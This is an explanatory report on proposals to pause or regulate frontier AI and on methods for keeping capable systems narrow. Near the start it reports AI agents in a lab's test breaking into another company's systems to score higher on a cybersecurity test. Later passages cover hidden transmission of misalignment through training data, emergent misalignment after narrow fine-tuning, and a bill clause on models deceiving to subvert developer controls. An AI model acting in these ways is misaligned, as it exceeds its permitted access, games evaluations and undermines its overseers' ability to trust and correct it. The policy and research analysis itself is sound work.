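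The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers and how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. At that rate, a training run after a six-month halt would perform as well as one 1.7 times its size before the halt, and after five years, as well as one 243 times its size. The second figure is too high for a real halt, because researchers need large experiments to find better methods and a halt would prevent many of those experiments. But it explains why the treaty's drafters want to restrict research as well as training.

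Chips are harder to deal with, because the treaty lets factories keep making them under supervision, so they would accumulate during the halt. The obvious remedy is to end the halt gradually. Carlsmith compares a sensible regime to a "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to meet stricter safety standards before each step up in capability. Regulators could raise the limit a little, test the new models, and only then raise it again. This answers the objection well if someone is in control when the halt ends. But if the halt collapses because a major power withdraws from the treaty, nobody will raise the limit in stages, and the accumulated chips will be available to whoever moves first.

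### Rival states and surveillance

Labs can pause development on their own for a short time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. But if a lab paused indefinitely, it would let its rivals overtake it, and the stakes are higher between countries. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

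Scher and colleagues want the same condition, so it is less of a refusal than it sounds. Their treaty gives the United States and China equal vetoes and relies on inspection rather than trust. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, but think this would change if leaders understood the danger. Carlsmith adds that a government that believed in the danger could have good reason to stop as long as its rival did too. A government that assumes its rival will obviously cheat, and decides it must cheat as well, could therefore cause the race it expects.

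Carlsmith also points out that rival states would have difficulty agreeing to end a halt, a problem that advocates of a halt tend to overlook. Within a country, a company can show its safety case to a neutral regulator, but no such regulator exists between countries. If American developers had to show an international body how their next model worked, they would expect the details to reach Beijing, where the information could help a secret project. A treaty that stops all development avoids this problem until someone wants to resume.

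A secret project is a serious worry in any case. Assuming methods improve at a similar rate, Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match the halted frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. It may take less time, since Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

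Enforcing a ban on training would require catching cheats. According to Constantin, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected to Hendrycks on stage that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

At first, the treaty would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and allow it to be monitored. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. But if researchers kept improving their methods at the old rate, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would be too many. The alternative is to stop the research, which would require the state to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands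 or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers would be enough. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing such research would be "extremely scary".

Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a halt of two or three years but strong against one of several decades. The treaty's drafters reply that the present course is worse for liberty, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a fair point if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but it doesn't make the surveillance any less dangerous. A government that had built such a system might also be reluctant to dismantle it after the halt.

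Timing is a further problem. Scher and colleagues wrote that limits on training would be enough only if they came before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. Amodei says the industry has begun to cross that line, yet Hendrycks's version of the pause would still let labs sell access to their models. A halt today would probably need to be more intrusive than the one drafted in 2025.

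### When biologists stopped

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) as cases in which society had already "hit pause". Biologists have stopped work on request several times.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Several conditions favoured the moratorium. The scientists who proposed it did this kind of research themselves, the field was small, public grants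 paid for much of the work, and they used the letter to propose a meeting to decide what came next. Frontier AI is also developed by a small number of organisations, but unlike the researchers in 1974, they have customers waiting for the next result.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They were responding to public alarm over two studies, by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, who both joined the pause. It held, and the researchers extended it to about a year. However, Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their main results and published them during the pause. An AI lab would give up similarly little if it paused development after training a model and spent the year selling that model.

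In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked privately funded scientists to stop too. Researchers who depended on federal grants had little choice, although officials later let about half of the affected projects resume. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system for reviewing individual proposals. The government could maintain the pause because it was paying for the work. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a government would need a law to impose a similar pause.

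Heritable genome editing is the case in which a scientist defied the call to halt. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Future of Life Institute set almost the same two conditions for superintelligence ten years later. The summit's organisers had no power to punish anyone. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth in China of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists were appalled, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

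Nearly everyone in the field respected the summit's declaration, but He Jiankui broke it with only a small team. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a lone scientist is less of a threat to an AI halt than to a ban on gene editing, at least until methods improve. Companies and states are more of a threat because they have more to gain. He Jiankui gained mainly notoriety and announced his result publicly, while a developer that broke an AI halt could gain a decisive lead and would have good reason to keep it secret.

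States have also given up technologies that seemed to offer a strategic advantage. They abandoned most of the thirty or more nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Such decisions are probably more common than people realise, because a weapon that nobody builds leaves little trace, though it is often hard to tell whether a government held back out of caution or because it concluded that the weapon wouldn't work. Restraint seems to have been easiest where success was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way, whereas frontier AI labs sell each model while they train the next.

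## The case for government regulation

A law removes much of a lab's worry that its rivals will carry on if it holds back. Only a state can bind every company in its territory, so a company that obeys doesn't lose customers to a domestic rival that refuses. Carlsmith regards solving coordination problems that private actors won't solve by themselves as one of the basic functions of a state.

Carlsmith would ban dangerous AI development until a neutral third party certified that the developer had met clear safety standards. Nuclear plants and airliners already need detailed safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and Carlsmith thinks a company that risks killing everyone should produce one at least as detailed. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense".

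Complying with regulation still disadvantages some companies somewhat. A cap on capability hurts the leading lab most, since the others can keep improving until they reach it, while the fixed cost of audits and reports is hardest on small companies. But a lab that stops alone can lose its whole business, which is a far stronger deterrent than either of these burdens.

### Aguirre's limits on general systems

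A legislature could use this power to limit general systems directly. Under Aguirre's proposals, companies would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run their models, and the law would cap both amounts. The training cap would keep models from becoming too powerful, and the running cap would keep them from working too fast. Aguirre also wants chip makers to build the limits into AI chips, much as phone makers build in security features.

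Neither cap depends on how many kinds of task a system can do. A very large weather model could exceed the training cap, while a chatbot that needed less computation could still discuss any subject. Computation is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a system is.

Strict liability makes a company pay even for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, which the usual negligence rule does not. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a highly autonomous general system would earn a lab an extra $10 billion a year but had a 2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, or $20 billion a year in expected damage. Under the negligence rule, a careful lab would still build the system, because it would keep the profit and pay nothing for the damage. Under strict liability, it would expect a net loss of $10 billion a year, so it would have good reason not to build it.

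However, a company can't pay more than it has. If the lab in the example were worth $300 billion, its expected bill would fall to $6 billion a year and the system would look profitable again. After human extinction, no one would be left to collect damages. Strict liability therefore works best for accidents that leave the company solvent and the courts functioning.

In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says companies should pay for harms when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that regulation should add to existing liability rather than replace it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

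To address the worst risks, Aguirre would require developers of the most dangerous systems to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability both before development and before deployment. Weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter rules.

This package wouldn't necessarily keep AI narrow. A lab could escape strict liability by removing a model's autonomy while keeping it general and very capable, so that it only answers questions. The result would be Tool AI, which Aguirre wants but which is broader than what Rossin wants. Aguirre concedes that the political will is missing, and expects that if it comes in time, it will come from widespread realisation of what the labs are doing.

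### Duties without limits: the EU AI Act and SB 53

No legislature has passed anything like Aguirre's package. The laws now in force allow general systems and attach duties to them.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider sells it. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 add a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold. AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as general-purpose, would probably fall outside the definition too, because it produces molecular structures.

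The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

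These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies.

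Developers may be able to avoid the Act by not selling their models. Its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a lab that kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research would have a good argument that the Act didn't cover that model. This is a serious gap if the main danger comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones.

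California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a "foundation model", a term it defines partly by "generality of output". These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company that large. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill.

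SB 53 could in principle help Rossin. A company writes its own framework, but the state can penalise the company for breaking it. If a lab promised in its framework to keep its systems narrow as a safety measure, the promise would have some legal force. However, the lab could later change the framework if it published its reasons.

### The bills in Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law at the start of December 2026. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the same day and had no further action by September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

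The bill uses the same 10²⁶ figure as SB 53, and according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it counts later modifications of a model as well as the original training. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* lists heavier duties for developers that spend more on AI, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says that large developers would need a yearly audit, and that "catastrophic" means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The bill's text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also make developers report a model's use of deception to subvert their controls as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke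 it.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators include the majority leader, John Thune, and senior members of both parties, so the bill is a serious attempt to legislate. In mid-September, however, they had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

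Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

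To block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would still have to persuade a judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

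Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But safety advocates were furious, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, saying that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

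### Amodei's five principles and the speed limit

Amodei outlined how on 30 November, in five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, summarises them:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
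3. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's, an idea the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also favours.
4. A lab would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Labs could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

This is much stronger than the October draft, in which evaluators needed no licence and only a court could block a model. It also covers the internal work that the EU's definition may miss.

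The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If each new model helps researchers build the next one sooner, the interval between models could shrink from months to weeks. A compulsory wait before each model can start work on its successor would set a minimum interval. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. The table shows how many generations of model a lab could produce in a year with such a wait.

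| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait makes little difference while models take half a year to build, but it would limit even an extremely fast lab to about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The table exaggerates the effect in one respect, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A wait also does not limit how much each generation improves, so the speed limit depends on the fifth principle to catch a single big jump.

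Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for years, thinks a 14-day wait per model generation is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to slow down slightly. He assumes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would reach a critical level after six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while the legally required waits would add 360 to 540 days, which is about the delay Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

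The speed limit also comes closer to narrowness than any other American proposal. A general model would be barred from one particular kind of work for two or three months, but it would keep all its abilities, and the lab could sell it for everything else.

### Is effective regulation doomed?

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | What it does to general systems |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's package | Proposal | Caps computation and penalises the combination of generality, autonomy and intelligence |
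| EU AI Act | In force | Requires testing and risk reduction; the Commission can withdraw a model |
| SB 53 | In force | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Requires frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Requires outside evaluation; a court can block a model in extreme cases |
| Amodei's principles | Outline | Require testing, waiting periods and safety thresholds |

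None of these would require a system to be narrow. Whether that supports Rossin's premise that effective regulation is "doomed to fail" depends on what "effective" means.

If "effective" regulation means a binding safety law for frontier AI, it already exists. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws, and Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three state laws. If "effective" means a law that would stop labs from building AGI, nobody has passed one, and Newsom's veto suggests that stricter bills are harder to pass. The second meaning allows a fairer comparison, since Rossin's request is also meant to stop AGI.

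No frontier lab has agreed to keep its systems narrow, so voluntary restraint is not more promising than regulation. Regulators can also build on existing law, since the EU already has a definition of generality, an office that evaluates models and the power to withdraw them. A legislature can tighten a law more easily than it can create one. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether large companies will change their behaviour to avoid its fines, or to conclude that regulation will fail.

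### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. The argument is that an established company can afford lawyers and auditors, so it benefits from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

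The thresholds in Anthropic's proposals answer this fairly well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups earn or spend that much, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

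Karpf makes a more damaging version of the charge. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and that it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own rules. The leaked draft is good evidence for this, because a company that wanted to look responsible while keeping the government from stopping its models might write something very similar.

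But Karpf objects to industry control, and the remedy for that is more state control. Karpf notes that supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires it, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the Commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively. If companies can bend a law to suit themselves while legislators and journalists are watching, they can bend a voluntary promise more easily. The risk of capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer voluntary restraint, though it is a reason to keep the labs from drafting the law.

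### Slow laws and fast models

Amodei warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years it can take Congress to act. The EU's experience supports his concern. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later.

Acting early is also difficult, because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first. A detailed safety law in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

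A legislature can avoid part of this dilemma by creating an agency and letting it update the rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, so that Congress has to act quickly only once. Under Anthropic's framework, the thresholds would be reviewed at least once a year, and measures of capability would eventually replace computation. But the company's draft bill, as Hashim complains, would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Every improvement would have needed another act of Congress, at a time when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

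California moved faster than the European Union or the federal government. Its legislature passed SB 53 in less than a year, so Congress's slowness matters less if states remain free to act.

### Losing ground to China

American law can't bind a lab in China that doesn't sell to Americans. If regulation slows American companies enough for a Chinese one to overtake them, it may only change who builds the dangerous system.

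This objection is strong only if China will race whatever America does, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is certain to race, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival would go slowly.

Even on that assumption, a country with a lead can use part of it to work on safety and try to lower the 50%. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If every 60-to-90-day wait delayed American labs by its full length, and Chinese labs lost no time, that lead would last two to six generations of models. That is enough for modest regulation but not for a long halt. Amodei wants to extend the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz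 agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room for reasonable precautions.

### Pre-emption of state law

The last objection, from people who want strong regulation, is that a federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a uniform national standard. This is reasonable, since a lab sells the same model in every state, and filling in different forms for each one doesn't make the model safer. Companies may also accept a federal law only because it promises a single standard.

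Federal legislation could remove existing state safeguards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Hashim says the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override those laws, and that Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that Anthropic's draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

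A badly written law can therefore do more damage than a failed request to the labs, because the failed request leaves existing rules in place. The remedy is to make the federal law a minimum. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June framework, says that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. Cimino admitted in October that the draft's wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough", and by the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

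## Whether a capable system can be kept narrow, and at what cost

Rossin's request, the exemptions in the draft treaty and Aguirre's safe harbour all assume that developers can build systems that are both very capable and narrow. They have done so in some fields, with chess programs and AlphaFold, but it is less clear that they can for the work people now give large language models, such as programming, research and medical advice. The strongest systems for that work are general, largely because of how developers train them.

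### How broad training produces broad ability

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer takes an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable.

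Nobody chooses which skills a model picks up in pretraining. The text includes chemistry lessons, court judgments and computer programs, and a model that has learned some chemistry is better at predicting the next word of a chemistry lesson. Pretraining therefore rewards almost any skill that helps people write, and even a little text on a subject can be enough to teach it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recalls that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. The paper says that pretraining gives models abilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that later training makes those abilities usable.

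Skills also build on one another. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a system can learn an advanced skill only after learning all the simpler skills it requires. Broad data is more likely than narrow data to teach those simpler skills.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed that training small neural networks on easy tasks can help them learn a harder one. Each network received a string of zeros and ones and had to determine whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones. Four easy tasks involved four positions each, and a hard task involved all sixteen. When the training data included both the easy and hard tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task, typically within 200 million examples. When the data included only the hard task, none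 of the 40 had learned it after two billion examples. A network that can already do the easy tasks only has to combine their four answers to do the hard one.

The researchers call this task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. So a narrow skill sometimes requires broad training, but nobody knows how often.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the successful behaviour more likely. At this stage too, training on one kind of task can improve performance on others. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found that reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised the model's scores on text-based tests of knowledge and reasoning.

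Labs may also have less reason to discard data as they get more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but large models that trained for long enough did best on the raw text. They even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. The filters selected for quality rather than subject, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs virology to be good at law. The crossover could also be far off for a full-sized web collection. The researchers estimate that raw text might overtake one standard filter there at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times the threshold in California's SB 53.

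### Building a specialist from the start

The surest way to keep a system narrow is to train it only on data from its field. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and from databases of protein sequences. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the position of each atom. More computing power would let it predict more proteins, but it still couldn't write an email or make a plan, so the remaining dangers are limited to those of its own field.

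Specialized systems of this kind are also easier to check. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that people can audit and certify a well-tuned narrow system as long as its inputs resemble its training data, and can replace it with a better one without redesigning everything around it. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case for language models that learn only one field. A structural engineering model trained on validated physics simulations could not answer questions about anything else. The paper counts this as an advantage because the model would be much less likely to give a confident wrong answer to an unfamiliar problem.

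AlphaFold's problem was unusually well suited to a narrow system because it had clear inputs, clear outputs and many known correct answers. Programming is harder to isolate. Customers describe what they want in ordinary language, and they want software for hospitals, tax offices and shipping companies, so a good programming assistant has to know something about all of these. A lab that honestly tried to build a system only for programming might therefore end up with a fairly general one.

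### Filtering the training data

A lab can also train a general model without text on a dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A looser version used a second program to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters.

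On one form of test, the filtered models did no better than random guessing on the subject, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They remained substantially less knowledgeable about the subject even after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

However, the filtered models still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore recover much of the removed knowledge, although O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person could use the same search engine without the model's help.

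Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects. The method worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

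The result from a much larger model is less encouraging. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

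One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, so it kept K3's existing knowledge. Another is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that can find bugs to fix can often find bugs to exploit, even if documents about cyberattacks are deleted from its training data.

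Facts about a virus are easier to withhold from a model than a skill it can assemble from other skills. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly fear skills of this kind, such as planning, persuasion and AI research. Even perfect filtering would leave a general model with a gap in its knowledge. To make the model narrow, a lab would have to keep one subject and discard nearly all the others, which amounts to building a specialist from the start.

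### Removing skills after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove an ability from a model. In one common method, developers adjust the model's parameters so that its internal response to the unwanted material becomes noise, while its other responses stay much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that unlearning can make models substantially safer, though they lose some good uses. It also finds that developers have struggled to make open-weight models withstand harmful retraining.

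The main difficulty is that the same parameters serve wanted and unwanted abilities, so unlearning tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REX and compares it with nine existing ones. The tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model made up partly of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. REX adds new experts, trains only the new ones on the hazardous material and the old ones on everything else, and then deletes the new ones. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%.

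| Version of Qwen3.5 | Score after removal | Score after ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The original model scored 83.2%, so ordinary further training undid most of what the best existing method had achieved, even though the training was not meant to restore the dangerous knowledge. Such training undid far less of what REX had achieved.

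Developers can also build removable parts into a model during pretraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model performed much like one that had never seen that material, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

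Such methods are promising against misuse, because they limit what customers can do with a model. They do less about loss of control, because the developer still has the complete model and its staff may run it every day to write code or do research.

### Shrinking a general model

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, and pruning means deleting parts of a model that a task doesn't seem to need. Michaud and colleagues compared both with training a small model from scratch. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and briefly retrained it on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than models they had distilled or trained from scratch. Pruning also did best in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits.

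A lab that already has a general model can therefore get a good specialist fairly cheaply, but Rossin's aim is to keep labs from building that general model. The smaller model also may not be very narrow. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned language model had lost its other skills. In their small networks, even after they pruned as hard as they could for one task, a little retraining often partly restored an unrelated task. Extra training that pushed a network to rely on fewer neurons (the small units that make it up) removed the unrelated task completely, but only in these artificial examples.

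In the Llama experiment, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well, after some retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. That suggests the model has no separate section for Python that a developer could extract. According to Michaud and colleagues, if a general model's intelligence is a large collection of skills for particular tasks, developers should in principle be able to extract strong specialists from it. But if it comes from a single method of reasoning that the model applies to everything, a specialist as strong as the general model may be very hard to make.

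Distillation can also pass on more than the intended skill. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned as well. The effect seems to depend on both models being derived from the same one, so a lab could probably avoid it by starting from a different model.

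### When narrow training has broad effects

Most companies that want a specialist model take the simpler option of fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on their task. Fine-tuning makes the model better at the task but leaves most of its other abilities in place. It can also change the model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The first model had apparently learned something about bad intentions as well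 as code.

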